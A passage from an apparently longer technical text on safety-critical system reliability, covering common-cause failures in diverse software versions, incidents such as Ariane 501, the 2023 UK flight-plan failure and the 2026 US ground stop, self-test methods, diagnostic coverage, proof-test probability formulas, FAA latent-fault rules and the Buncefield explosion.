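
If versions failed independently, the probability that two fail together would be only $(E[\theta])^2$. The variance of $\theta$ is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is hardly ever true. Suppose that half of all versions fail on one input in 1,000 and that no version fails on the rest. A single version then fails on 500 inputs per million. Two versions fail together on 250 per million, while independence predicts 0.25 per million. These shared failures occur because the teams faced the same difficult problem, even though they never influenced each other.

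Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered N-version programming, and his colleagues objected that the experiment used students as programmers, ran too few acceptance tests (200) and did not follow the strict rules they recommended for keeping versions diverse. *In Search of Effective Diversity* (1988), by Avižienis, Lyu and Schütz, reported few shared faults when teams followed such rules to write automatic landing software in six programming languages. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that most of their versions had been more than 99.9 percent reliable, and that anyone who relied on independence had to demonstrate it. The critics were probably right that better testing would have removed many of the faults, but it would not necessarily have made the remaining ones independent, because the faults that survive testing may be those every team finds hard to avoid.

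The same experiment also shows that diversity is useful. A single version failed on about 700 inputs per million on average. When Knight and Leveson combined the versions in groups of three and took a majority vote, the average fell to about 37 per million, a nineteenfold improvement. With independent failures it would have been about 1 per million, so a safety case that multiplied the versions' failure probabilities would have understated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

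Littlewood and Miller showed in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) that if teams have to use different methods, inputs that are difficult for one team may be easy for the other. The two teams' programs can then, in principle, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Designers can aim for this, but they cannot reliably measure beforehand whether they have achieved it. The same difficulty arises with AI models that check each other's work.

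In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012), Littlewood and Rushby considered a complex channel with a backup simple enough that it might contain no faults. A backup without faults never fails, however difficult the input. The chance that both channels fail is therefore at most the complex channel's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the backup contains any fault. If these are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the result is at most 1 in 100,000. This lets engineers multiply the two probabilities, but only if they can justify the 1 in 100, and their uncertainty about the two numbers may have a shared cause. This is a reason to prefer a short, thoroughly checked backup to a second complicated program.

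### Ariane 501: a backup with the same program

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996 carrying four scientific satellites. It had two inertial reference systems, which measured its position and movement. One was active, and the other was a backup ready to take over at once. The two systems had identical hardware and software.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the program in each unit tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The number was too large and caused an exception, a signal that the program cannot continue normally. The backup unit stopped first. The active unit stopped 72 milliseconds later for the same reason and sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to one side, and the rocket turned sharply,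 began to break up and then destroyed itself.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the official inquiry board's report, traces the software to the Ariane 4, whose horizontal speed built up much more slowly. The conversion belonged to a routine that aligned the system before launch. The routine served no purpose on the Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because this had once let the Ariane 4's launch crew restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Engineers had protected four of seven similar conversions against overflow. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, because they believed those values could not become too large. Nobody tested the units with the Ariane 5's flight path.

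The units were supposed to shut down after any exception. This makes sense if the exception comes from a random hardware fault, because the backup will almost certainly be healthy. It is the worst response to a software fault, because the backup runs the same program on almost the same data. For this fault, the beta factor was 100 percent. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead of stopping. The alignment routine could also have stopped on its own while the rest of the unit kept running, without affecting the flight.

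### The UK flight-plan failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the main flight-plan computer in Britain's air traffic system and its backup failed in very similar ways. The computer belonged to NATS, the company that runs most of the country's air traffic control, and extracted the British part of each flight plan for controllers.

One morning, a British air traffic control computer received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route passed two navigation points with the code DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in northern France. The program had found where the flight would enter British airspace and was searching for the point where it would leave. It found DVL, but matched it to Devils Lake, thousands of miles before the entry point. Because a flight cannot leave British airspace before entering it, the program raised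 an exception, and the computer shut itself down to avoid sending wrong data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan from the queue, and shut down too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

Controllers could still see and talk to aircraft, and the system had about four hours of flight plans stored. Staff then had to enter new plans by hand, which was so slow that NATS restricted the number of flights. Engineers restored the computer nearly six hours after it stopped. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure on 28 August 2023* (2024) found that the failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers' journeys.

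The system had processed more than 15 million plans before this one. That record is good evidence about ordinary inputs but weak evidence about a rare combination that has never come up. Stopping was a reasonable way to protect controllers from wrong data, but the program needed only to set the one plan aside for a person to check and carry on with the next. A diverse backup might have helped, but containing the bad plan would have been simpler and would also have kept the main computer running.

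### The US ground stop of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, trouble in the network that links American air traffic facilities led the FAA to halt departures nationwide. It began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, and departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. Radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The stop disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026).

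Officials' early explanations changed quickly. That night Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed overloaded old technology, according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026). The next day he blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance, according to *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026). By Monday the FAA had described a surge of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026) names two suspected sources with newly installed routers, a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. On 17 November Duffy said investigators had recreated the events at El Dorado but still did not know the underlying cause, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

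Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress a much more detailed account on 1 December. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) and WOND Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) report this sequence:

1. On 21 October a technician tried to install a new router in El Dorado, failed and suspended the work.
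2. The technician tried again on 13 November, without knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. The fault kept the router from configuring itself properly.
3. The technician forced the installation through.
4. The resulting configuration set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread through the network to the control centres.

Bedford called this a preliminary finding. The day before, L3Harris (2026), the contractor managing the network and carrying out the upgrade, had blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. It did not mention a forced installation. Both accounts could be true, since an incompatibility might explain why one bad installation had such wide effects. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that Bedford also spoke of a "design flaw" that nobody had noticed until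 three elements coincided. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, told Burke that the device had worked exactly as configured.

On 2 December Duffy blamed a wrong configuration by L3Harris and poor monitoring of the network, and admitted that the FAA should have supervised the work better. According to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), the department then asked its inspector general to investigate the contractor. L3Harris welcomed the investigation but denied Duffy's claim that it had failed to hand over test logs. All the parties agree on the flood of messages, but each has a stake in where the blame falls, so the division of responsibility remains uncertain.

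The FAA had introduced procedures for network changes after a similar outage in 2009, but they did not prevent this outage, and Bedford told Congress that he doubted they had been effective. According to Burke, the government said that 68 similar devices installed earlier had caused no trouble, although MPR News reports that the router in Texas had problems too.

Containment also failed. A bad installation at one radio site should at worst have left controllers without that site. Instead, the flood overloaded older equipment elsewhere, and controllers had intermittent problems on both their primary and backup lines. The backup gave little protection because the same disturbance could reach both lines. The network stabilized only after L3Harris isolated the two suspected sites. As a precaution, the FAA also disabled what Duffy described as the broadcast ability of more than 60 similar routers.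 Both measures contained the fault, but people had to apply them after it had spread. An automatic limit on the messages that any one site can send could have acted much earlier.

Halting departures kept aircraft safely on the ground, but roughly 3,500 were already in the air and still needed controllers to guide them down. Ryan reports that enough radio frequencies and radar systems kept working for controllers to talk to these aircraft and track them. The ground stop kept more aircraft from joining them while the links were unreliable, but it led to nearly 10,000 cancelled flights that day and in the aftermath.

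## How a system tests itself

The Ariane 5's guidance units would have passed almost any self-test, because their hardware was healthy and their program ran as written. A *self-test* is a check that a system runs on itself, and it mostly finds faults such as broken parts and corrupted data. These faults can stay latent for years. For example, a controller that has held a valve open since the spring may have lost the ability to close it in June without any visible change in the plant.

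### At power-up

A computer can run its most thorough tests when it starts, because it isn't controlling anything yet and its working memory holds nothing worth keeping. A typical memory test has three steps:

1. Write 0 into every cell.
2. Go through the cells in order. Check that each one still holds 0, then write 1 into it.
3. Go back through them in reverse order. Check that each one still holds 1, then write 0 into it.

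A cell stuck at 0 or 1 fails one of the checks. The order of the steps lets the test also catch faults in the wiring that selects the cells. If a broken address line makes two addresses lead to the same cell, a program that writes to one address at a time and reads it straight back will find nothing wrong. In the test above, step 2 writes a 1 through the first address and then reads that 1 at the second address, where there should be a 0.

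This test would erase the program, so engineers check program memory with a *checksum*, a number calculated from the entire contents and stored with them. The computer repeats the calculation at start-up and compares the results. Simple addition makes a weak checksum, because 10, 20 and 30 have the same sum as 11, 19 and 30. Most systems use a cyclic redundancy check, which keeps the remainder of a kind of long division. A 32-bit version misses a random corruption about once in four billion cases. A matching checksum shows that the program has not changed since the manufacturer installed it, but does not rule out mistakes in the original program.

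For circuits that calculate or measure, the test supplies an input with a known answer. It might multiply two fixed numbers, or connect a 2.5-volt reference to an input and check the reading. Many chips for cars have built-in circuitry that sends test patterns through their logic and checks the output. These tests destroy the data in the chip's storage elements, so the chip needs a reset afterwards, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. Cars therefore commonly run them when the driver turns the key on or off.

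### While the system is running

A start-up test can't find a fault that arises an hour later, and some industrial controllers run for years without a restart, so background tests run whenever the processor has spare time. The program copies the contents of a small block of memory elsewhere, tests the block, restores the contents and moves on to the next block. A full pass through memory can take minutes or hours.

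A program can also check critical data every time it uses them. Daniels, who helped to write the Airbus A380's landing-gear software, describes this method in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). The software kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted. If one copy changed, the program restored it from the other two and recorded the event.

Range checks reject readings that a healthy sensor can't produce. Many industrial sensors signal their lowest value with a current of 4 milliamperes instead of zero, so that a broken wire, which carries no current, isn't mistaken for a valid low reading. Plausibility checks compare a reading with its own past or with other measurements. For instance, the level in a tank shouldn't rise while the inlet valve is closed.

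A *watchdog timer* guards against a program that hangs. It is a separate counter that runs down, and the program has to restart it at regular intervals, perhaps every 50 milliseconds. If the program gets stuck, the counter reaches zero, and the watchdog resets the computer or switches its outputs to the safe state. Because a program could get stuck in a loop that contains the restart command, some watchdogs also reject a restart that comes too early. Others require a code that the program can produce only if all its important tasks have run.

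Programmers can make a watchdog ineffective by restarting it from an interrupt routine, a short piece of code that the hardware triggers at fixed times whatever the main program is doing. The routine then keeps restarting the watchdog after the main program has stopped. In a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a Toyota Camry crash, the software expert Michael Barr testified that the car's watchdog had this weakness and could fail to detect that individual tasks had stopped. The jury found against Toyota, which denied that its software had caused the crash.

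*Test pulses* check outputs that rarely change. A transistor that supplies power to a valve can fail in the "on" position, and nobody would notice until the valve had to close. To detect this, the controller switches the output off for a millisecond or less, too briefly for the valve to move, and reads back the voltage. If the voltage doesn't drop, the transistor has failed, and the controller cuts the power through a second switch in series. Without that second switch, the controller could detect the fault but not make the valve safe. The pulses can also disturb equipment that reacts fast enough to respond to them.

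### On command

Some tests need a person to take the system out of service or to see the result. A lamp-test button lights every warning lamp so that the crew can spot a dead one. After replacing a part, a technician can start a longer test that moves an actuator through its full travel. The take-off warning check that airlines introduced after Northwest 255 is another example. The most thorough of these tests overlap with proof tests, the periodic manual tests for faults that automatic tests miss.

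### Diagnostic coverage

*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures, weighted by rate, that automatic tests detect:

$$DC = \frac{\sum \lambda_{DD}}{\sum \lambda_{DD} + \sum \lambda_{DU}}$$

Here $\lambda_{DD}$ is the rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect, and $\lambda_{DU}$ is the rate of those they miss. Failures that leave the system safe count toward neither rate. The table shows an invented controller without test pulses, with rates in failures per billion hours.

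| Part | Dangerous failures | Share detected | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 300 | 90% | 270 | 30 |
| Memory | 400 | 99% | 396 | 4 |
| Input circuit | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Output switch | 200 | 0% | 0 | 200 |
| Whole controller | 1,000 | 75.6% | 756 | 244 |

The output switch accounts for 200 of the 244 undetected failures. A perfect memory test would remove only 4 of them. Test pulses that detected 95 percent of the switch's failures would cut the undetected total to 54 and raise coverage to 94.6 percent.

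Manufacturers have a strong incentive to arrive at a high figure for diagnostic coverage. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, and each level allows only a tenth of the dangerous failures of the level below. *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics*, an article by the chip maker Analog Devices, explains how self-tests limit the level a manufacturer can claim for a part without redundancy. The standard uses a measure related to diagnostic coverage, the share of all failures that are either safe or detected. Below 60 percent, the manufacturer can't claim any level for a complex part of this kind. At 99 percent, it can claim level 3 if the part meets the other requirements.

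### The time budget

Detecting a fault helps only if the system can still do something about it. The time to detect the fault plus the time to react must be shorter than the time for which the process can bear the fault:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{react}} < t_{\text{bear}}$$

Suppose a motor can run at the wrong speed for 500 milliseconds before it hurts someone. A self-test starts every 200 milliseconds and takes 20. In the worst case, the fault arises just after the test has checked that part of the circuit, so up to 220 milliseconds pass before the next test finishes. To avoid false alarms, the controller immediately repeats a failed test, which takes another 20. Cutting the power and braking the motor takes 160. The total is 400 milliseconds, which is within the 500-millisecond limit. If the controller waited for the next scheduled test instead, the total would be 580 milliseconds,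 which is too long.

How quickly a system must catch a fault depends on the hazard. A heating system may have minutes, but on the Therac-25 even 0.3 seconds was too long. When no periodic test is fast enough, designers need a continuous check, such as comparison between two channels, or memory that corrects flipped bits as the processor reads them.

### The NASA and Bendix experiment of 1981

An early NASA study, *Measurement of Fault Latency in a Digital Avionic Mini Processor* (McGough and Swern, 1981), found that coverage depends heavily on which faults the engineers choose to inject. McGough and Swern simulated a real flight-control computer made by their employer, Bendix, down to its individual logic gates. The simulation ran 25,000 times slower than the real computer, so one second of operation took almost seven hours.

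The only requirement for the self-test was to detect at least 95 percent of faults. The resulting program had 2,000 instructions, divided into 241 subtests that together exercised every type of instruction the computer had. McGough and Swern then injected faults at random, one at a time, mostly by forcing a point in the circuit to stay at 0 or 1.

The self-test detected 97.9 percent of the faults injected at the pins of the chips, which met its target, but only 86.5 percent of those injected at the gates inside the chips, which did not. The share of missed faults was more than six times as high at the gates. Engineers usually injected faults at the pins because they could reach the pins on real hardware.

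Only 46 of the 241 subtests detected any fault. McGough and Swern called most of the subtests redundant, although one that detected nothing in this sample of faults might still detect a fault outside it. More than half of the detected faults were found because the computer never completed the first subtest, a failure that a watchdog can detect.

Ordinary programs were even worse at revealing faults. In three of the programs that McGough and Swern ran, about 60 percent of the gate faults had not changed the output after eight repetitions. An earlier study with a much simpler simulated processor had a similar result, which contradicted the prevailing belief that most hardware faults ruin a computation. Comparing the outputs of two computers would also have missed these faults until they changed an output.

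The exact percentages are uncertain. McGough and Swern had almost no data on how chips really fail and called their assumptions "conjectural". Some of the faults they injected could never have affected the computer's behaviour, and these were very hard to identify. All the faults were permanent, so the results don't cover brief disturbances. Still, the difference in coverage between pin faults and gate faults shows why a claim of 95 percent coverage means little without a list of the faults tested.

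Engineers now inject faults in several ways. Chip designers use software that lists every possible fault of a given type and simulates the self-test against each one. To calculate diagnostic coverage, they count only the faults that could endanger someone, as Semiconductor Engineering explains. Once the hardware exists, engineers can use a debugger to flip bits in a running program's memory. Laboratories also expose electronics to particle beams. *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (Wise, 2026) describes one such beam at Los Alamos. A beam can produce faults nobody thought to list, but engineers can't choose which bit it hits.

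### How self-tests go wrong

Many self-tests skip part of the path that the system uses in operation. For example, a test pulse checks the transistor that switches a valve but not the valve itself. On Northwest Flight 255, the take-off warning system's self-monitoring did not detect that the system had lost power.

A test can also miss a fault that affects the test itself. If a watchdog and the processor it monitors share a clock and that clock slows down, the watchdog does not detect the delay. Similarly, a reference checksum calculated from an already corrupt program will not reveal the corruption. On the Therac-25, the program that moved the turntable also checked its position. The usual remedy is to give the test its own clock, power supply or sensor.

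False alarms become frequent when tests run often. If electrical noise makes a healthy system fail a test once in 100,000 runs, a test that runs every second will produce nearly one false alarm a day. Industry guidance that Daniels summarises recommends running a failed test a second time. If the disturbances were independent, two failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in 300 years. In practice, a disturbance may last long enough to spoil both runs, and a longer pause between them uses more of the time budget.

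A test can leave the system unable to do its job. When the Three Mile Island accident began, two valves in the emergency water supply to the steam generators were closed, probably since a test two days earlier. The pumps started as designed, but the operators took eight minutes to discover that the valves were shut. Designers can reduce this risk with a test mode that is visible from the control room and ends automatically after a set time. If a test would be dangerous during operation, an interlock can block it, for example by allowing a test on an aircraft only while it is on the ground.

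### Testing the tests

A broken self-test may keep reporting no faults. Suppose a protective function has 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours and a self-test detects 99 percent of them, leaving 10 undetected. If the self-test stops working without warning, all 1,000 go undetected, a hundred times as many. Yet IEC 61508 doesn't count the loss of the test as a dangerous failure, because the protective function still works. Analog Devices uses a similar calculation to argue that such losses matter anyway.

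Standards differ in what they require of the diagnostics themselves. According to Analog Devices, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires designers to state how often their diagnostics fail but doesn't seem to require any test of them. ISO 26262, the standard for car electronics, has a separate measure for latent faults, including those in the safety mechanisms. For machinery, ISO 13849 limits how unreliable the diagnostics may be compared with the function they check. IEC 62061 lets designers either build the diagnostics to the same standard as the safety function or, if the proof-test interval is ten years, have them tested every two years.

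The most direct way to test a diagnostic is to give it a fault to find. At start-up, a program can stop restarting the watchdog and confirm that a reset follows. It can also store a value with one wrong bit and check that the error-correcting memory reports it. If a diagnostic fails its test, the protective function may still work, so designers can let the system run for a limited time until someone repairs the diagnostic. Each added check can also fail, so designers eventually have to rely on a check simple enough to trust, or on a person.

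### Corrupted data on the Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was flying from Cancún to Newark on autopilot, at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air, when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigators. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

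Two computers called ELACs control the A320's elevators and ailerons, the surfaces for pitch and roll. One is in control while the other monitors it and can take over. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025), identified ELAC 2 as the cause of the dive. Mechanics replaced it, and the system passed its test. Wise writes that the other computer noticed the problem within seconds and took over, but according to the BEA's notice, the dive itself probably happened during a switchover.

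On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data" that the flight controls depend on. A single high-energy particle can flip a bit in a chip without damaging the chip. The problem affected one model of flight control computer, the ELAC B, when it ran a recent software version, L104. AeroMorning reports that the ELAC B with earlier software and the newer ELAC E were not vulnerable.

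Regulators ordered airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next passenger flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, roughly half of all A320-family jets in service. About two-thirds of them needed only the older software, according to industry sources quoted by CTV News. By 1 December, Airbus had fewer than 100 aircraft left to modify. L104 had been a safety improvement intended to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update designed to protect against in-flight loss*.

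Software could make a computer more sensitive to radiation, because some of the errors radiation causes have to be caught by software. Flipped bits are common enough that aircraft computers have to cope with them routinely. During a solar storm two weeks after the JetBlue flight, the rate in aircraft memory may have reached 60 an hour per gigabyte, according to *Single Event Upset*, an analysis by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC. Airliners typically use error-correcting memory, but Daniels points out that it doesn't protect data inside the processor. Software has to catch errors there, for example by keeping extra copies of critical values.

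Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that lacked such copies and that the other channel didn't check. Soon after the recall, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin suggested in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025) that the new program might act on a condition that a flipped bit can easily make true. He also wondered whether the hardware differed between the two versions. Both engineers were guessing, because Airbus has not published the details.

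Investigators have only indirect evidence that radiation was the cause, despite the size of the recall. Thales, which makes the computers, examined them with NTSB investigators present, and Wise reports that they found no damage. Airbus ran different scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and identified radiation by ruling out every other cause. A flipped bit disappears as soon as the program overwrites it, so there may be nothing left to find. A log of corrupted values, like the one in the A380's landing-gear software, could have provided more direct evidence.

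Solar radiation now looks like an unlikely cause. SIDC notes that no burst of solar protons was under way on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible. The NTSB doesn't name a cause in its preliminary report, which AeroInside dates to 29 January 2026. In the text reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025), it calls the design of the computer's software a "possible contributing factor".

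The second computer restored level flight in time to save the aircraft but too late to protect people who were standing or loosely strapped in. A longer or stronger movement could have been much worse. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European regulator's emergency order in July, states that in the worst case the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The directive still bans L104 but allows later approved versions as well as L103+. As of August 2026, the NTSB had not yet published its final report.

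## Hidden faults and how often to test for them

Protective equipment is prone to latent faults because it spends most of its life idle. A switch that cuts off the flow to an overfull tank may wait twenty years for the level to rise that high, and until then a switch that can no longer cut off the flow looks just like a working one. When a pump that runs all day breaks down, by contrast, the flow stops and somebody notices. The faults in protective equipment that do become obvious are mostly the less dangerous ones, such as a switch cutting off the flow for no reason, which interrupts production at once.

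Automatic tests find some hidden faults, and engineers rely on periodic proof tests for the rest. The protection then depends on how often faults arise, how often someone tests for them, and what share of them the tests can find.

### The average chance of failure

Let $\lambda$ be the rate of dangerous failures that automatic tests miss, and $T$ the time between proof tests. Assume for now that a proof test finds every fault and that technicians repair it at once. The equipment then works just after each test, and the chance that it has such a failure $t$ hours later is about $\lambda t$, as long as $\lambda t$ is small. This chance rises from zero to about $\lambda T$ just before the next test.

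The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that a protective function does not work when it is needed. If the need can arise at any moment, the average over the interval is

$$PFD = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

Put differently, a fault arises on average halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for half an interval.

A tank's overfill cut-off might have one undetected dangerous failure per million hours and be tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Its probability of failure on demand would be $10^{-6} \times 8{,}760 / 2$, or 0.0044, so it would fail about once in 230 demands. If the normal controls let the level rise too high once in ten years, the tank would overflow about once in 2,300 years.

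### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 uses this probability to define its four safety integrity levels for functions that act no more than once a year.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

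For functions that act more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. To earn a level, any function must also meet the standard's requirements for redundancy and for how engineers develop the equipment.

At 0.0044, the overfill cut-off falls within level 2, but only if the proof test finds every fault. Few tests do. A technician may trigger the sensor by hand and listen for the alarm without closing the valve, or close the valve without checking whether it leaks. The faults that a test cannot find remain until someone overhauls or replaces the equipment. If the test finds a share $C$ of the faults, and the rest last until replacement after a time $M$, the formula becomes

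$$PFD = C\,\frac{\lambda T}{2} + (1-C)\,\frac{\lambda M}{2}.$$

Suppose the yearly test finds 80 percent of the faults and the company replaces the cut-off after ten years. The faults the test can find contribute 0.0035, and the 20 percent it misses contribute 0.0088, more than two-thirds of the total risk. The total is 0.0123, which drops the function to level 1.

Even monthly tests would lower the total only to 0.0091, just inside level 2. A yearly test that found 90 percent of the faults would lower it further, to 0.0083. The 61508 Association's *Staggered Proof Testing Coefficients* (2024), part of a British industry group's guidance on these calculations, notes that regulators in particular have begun to take an interest in limited test coverage.

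The 80 percent figure is usually a judgement. Engineers list the ways the equipment can fail and work out which of them the test would find, so a failure nobody thought of is missing from both the list and the test. The failure rate is easier to check because the test results provide evidence of it. With 100 such cut-offs, yearly tests should find about one broken unit a year. If they find five, the assumed rate is almost certainly too low. But this check works only if technicians record the condition in which they found each unit. If someone frees a sticky switch before testing it and then writes down "passed", the results won't show the fault.

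### Two channels and staggered tests

Now suppose the tank has two identical cut-offs, either of which can stop the flow alone. It is tempting to square the average for one channel, which gives $(\lambda T)^2/4$. This is too optimistic if technicians test both on the same day, because both channels are then most likely to be broken at the same time, just before the next test. The correct average for independent failures is

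$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (\lambda t)^2 \, dt = \frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3}.$$

Technicians can avoid this by staggering the tests, for example by testing one channel in January and the other in July. When one channel is due for a test, the other has then been tested fairly recently. The general formula from The 61508 Association gives the chance that two evenly staggered channels both fail as $5(\lambda T)^2/24$. For the overfill cut-offs with a perfect test, staggering lowers this chance from about 26 in a million to 16 in a million. With three channels, any one of which is enough, staggering cuts the chance that all three fail by two-thirds.

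The association describes the benefits for larger systems as considerable "on paper", and its caution is justified. If 5 percent of each channel's failures come from a shared cause, those failures add about 220 in a million when technicians test both channels together. That is far more than the total from independent failures.

Staggering the tests also reduces the risk from shared causes. If one event disables both channels, the next test of either channel reveals it, and the tank has a working cut-off again as soon as technicians repair that channel. With staggered tests, technicians check one of the two channels every six months instead of both every twelve, so the contribution from shared causes falls by half. In this example, the total drops from about 240 to 125 in a million. Separate test dates also make it less likely that a technician repeats the same mistake on both channels.

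### How aviation limits latent faults

Since 2024, US aviation rules have required airliner manufacturers to eliminate every significant latent fault where this is practical, for example with a monitor that alerts the crew. A latent fault is *significant* if it would be hazardous or catastrophic in combination with at least one other failure or event. Where elimination is impractical, manufacturers must minimize the time the fault can stay hidden. Neither requirement applies if the system would meet its safety limits even with the fault already present.

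The FAA accepts a hidden fault if it lasts no longer than one flight, or if its failure rate multiplied by its *exposure time* is at most 1 in 1,000. The exposure time is the time between checks that show the part works. The product, $\lambda T$, is the chance of a fault just before a check, which is twice the average that process engineers use. The overfill cut-off would need a test every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, to meet this limit.

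The FAA had proposed to put this limit in the rule. The avionics maker Garmin objected that the limit would then apply to a latent fault no matter how many other failures had to coincide with it, and the agency moved the limit to its guidance. Manufacturers may exceed the limit if meeting it would require complicated work between flights, when mechanics are more likely to make mistakes. The FAA considers it safer to do such work at a maintenance facility, even though the fault may stay hidden longer.

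The limit is binding where one latent fault and one further failure would together be catastrophic, as with the thrust reverser on the Lauda Air 767. The manufacturer must first show that it would be impractical to add more fault tolerance, and then meet three limits:

- The chance that the latent fault is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000. If several latent faults could combine with the same further failure, their chances count together.
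- Once the latent fault is present, the further failures that would complete the accident must together occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours.
- The catastrophe itself must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

If the latent fault uses up its whole allowance, the other failure can occur only about once in a million flight hours:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ hours}} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ hours}}$$

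If the other failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, the chance of the latent fault has to be ten times smaller, or 1 in 10,000.

A pair of failures can satisfy the last limit and still be unacceptable. In an FAA example, a latent fault arises four times in a million hours, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours. The second failure occurs once in 10 million hours. The two would combine to cause a catastrophe less than once in two billion flight hours. But the chance that the latent fault is present reaches 4 in 1,000 before each check, which is over the limit for latent faults. Checking every 250 hours would bring it within the limit. The extra limits make sense because the average risk across a fleet can be very low even when a few aircraft are one failure away from catastrophe. Limiting the latent fault keeps the number of such aircraft small, and limiting the second failure reduces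 the risk to the people on board them.

### Why the FAA prefers monitors to checks

The FAA calls periodic checks "undesirable" where practical and reliable monitoring could replace them. The main advantage of a monitor is that it can reveal a fault during the flight on which it arises, within a few hours at most, whereas a check every 1,000 hours can leave the fault hidden for months. Checks also depend on a pilot or mechanic doing them correctly and on schedule, and the FAA warns manufacturers about relying too heavily on such actions.

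Monitors can also fail or report faults that do not exist. The FAA therefore treats the loss of a monitor's warning as a separate failure condition, normally classed as "major". If an unannounced fault would be catastrophic, the combination of the fault and the loss of its warning must be as rare as any other catastrophic failure.

Checks are still necessary where no practical monitor exists. The 2024 rule requires manufacturers to list the essential checks among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. According to the FAA, manufacturers set such inspections as an industry practice before the rule, but the regulations did not require them to.

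### Buncefield: the stuck gauge

The Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, near London, had two systems to keep its tanks from overflowing. An automatic gauge measured the level in each tank and displayed it in the control room, with three alarms at increasing heights. Above the highest alarm, an independent switch was supposed to sound another alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. *Buncefield*, the official report by the Competent Authority (Britain's safety and environmental regulators), describes how both systems failed on the same night.

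On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol from a pipeline began to flow into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling. The supervisors usually relied on the three alarms, but all three took their readings from the same gauge, so none of them could go off. The switch did not respond either. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the tank's roof vents.

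The air was still, and a white cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and passers-by noticed it and alerted the staff. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

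Supervisors knew the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times since the tank returned from maintenance at the end of August, about once a week. Sometimes they freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and sometimes they called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. No one found out why it kept sticking. The supervisors did not record the incidents in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

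More than two and a half hours passed between the gauge sticking and the overflow. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm if the measured level did not fit the filling data, which might have alerted the staff in time. The staff had only one screen for the gauges, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others. The screen also showed a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and Motherwell had never tested the button.

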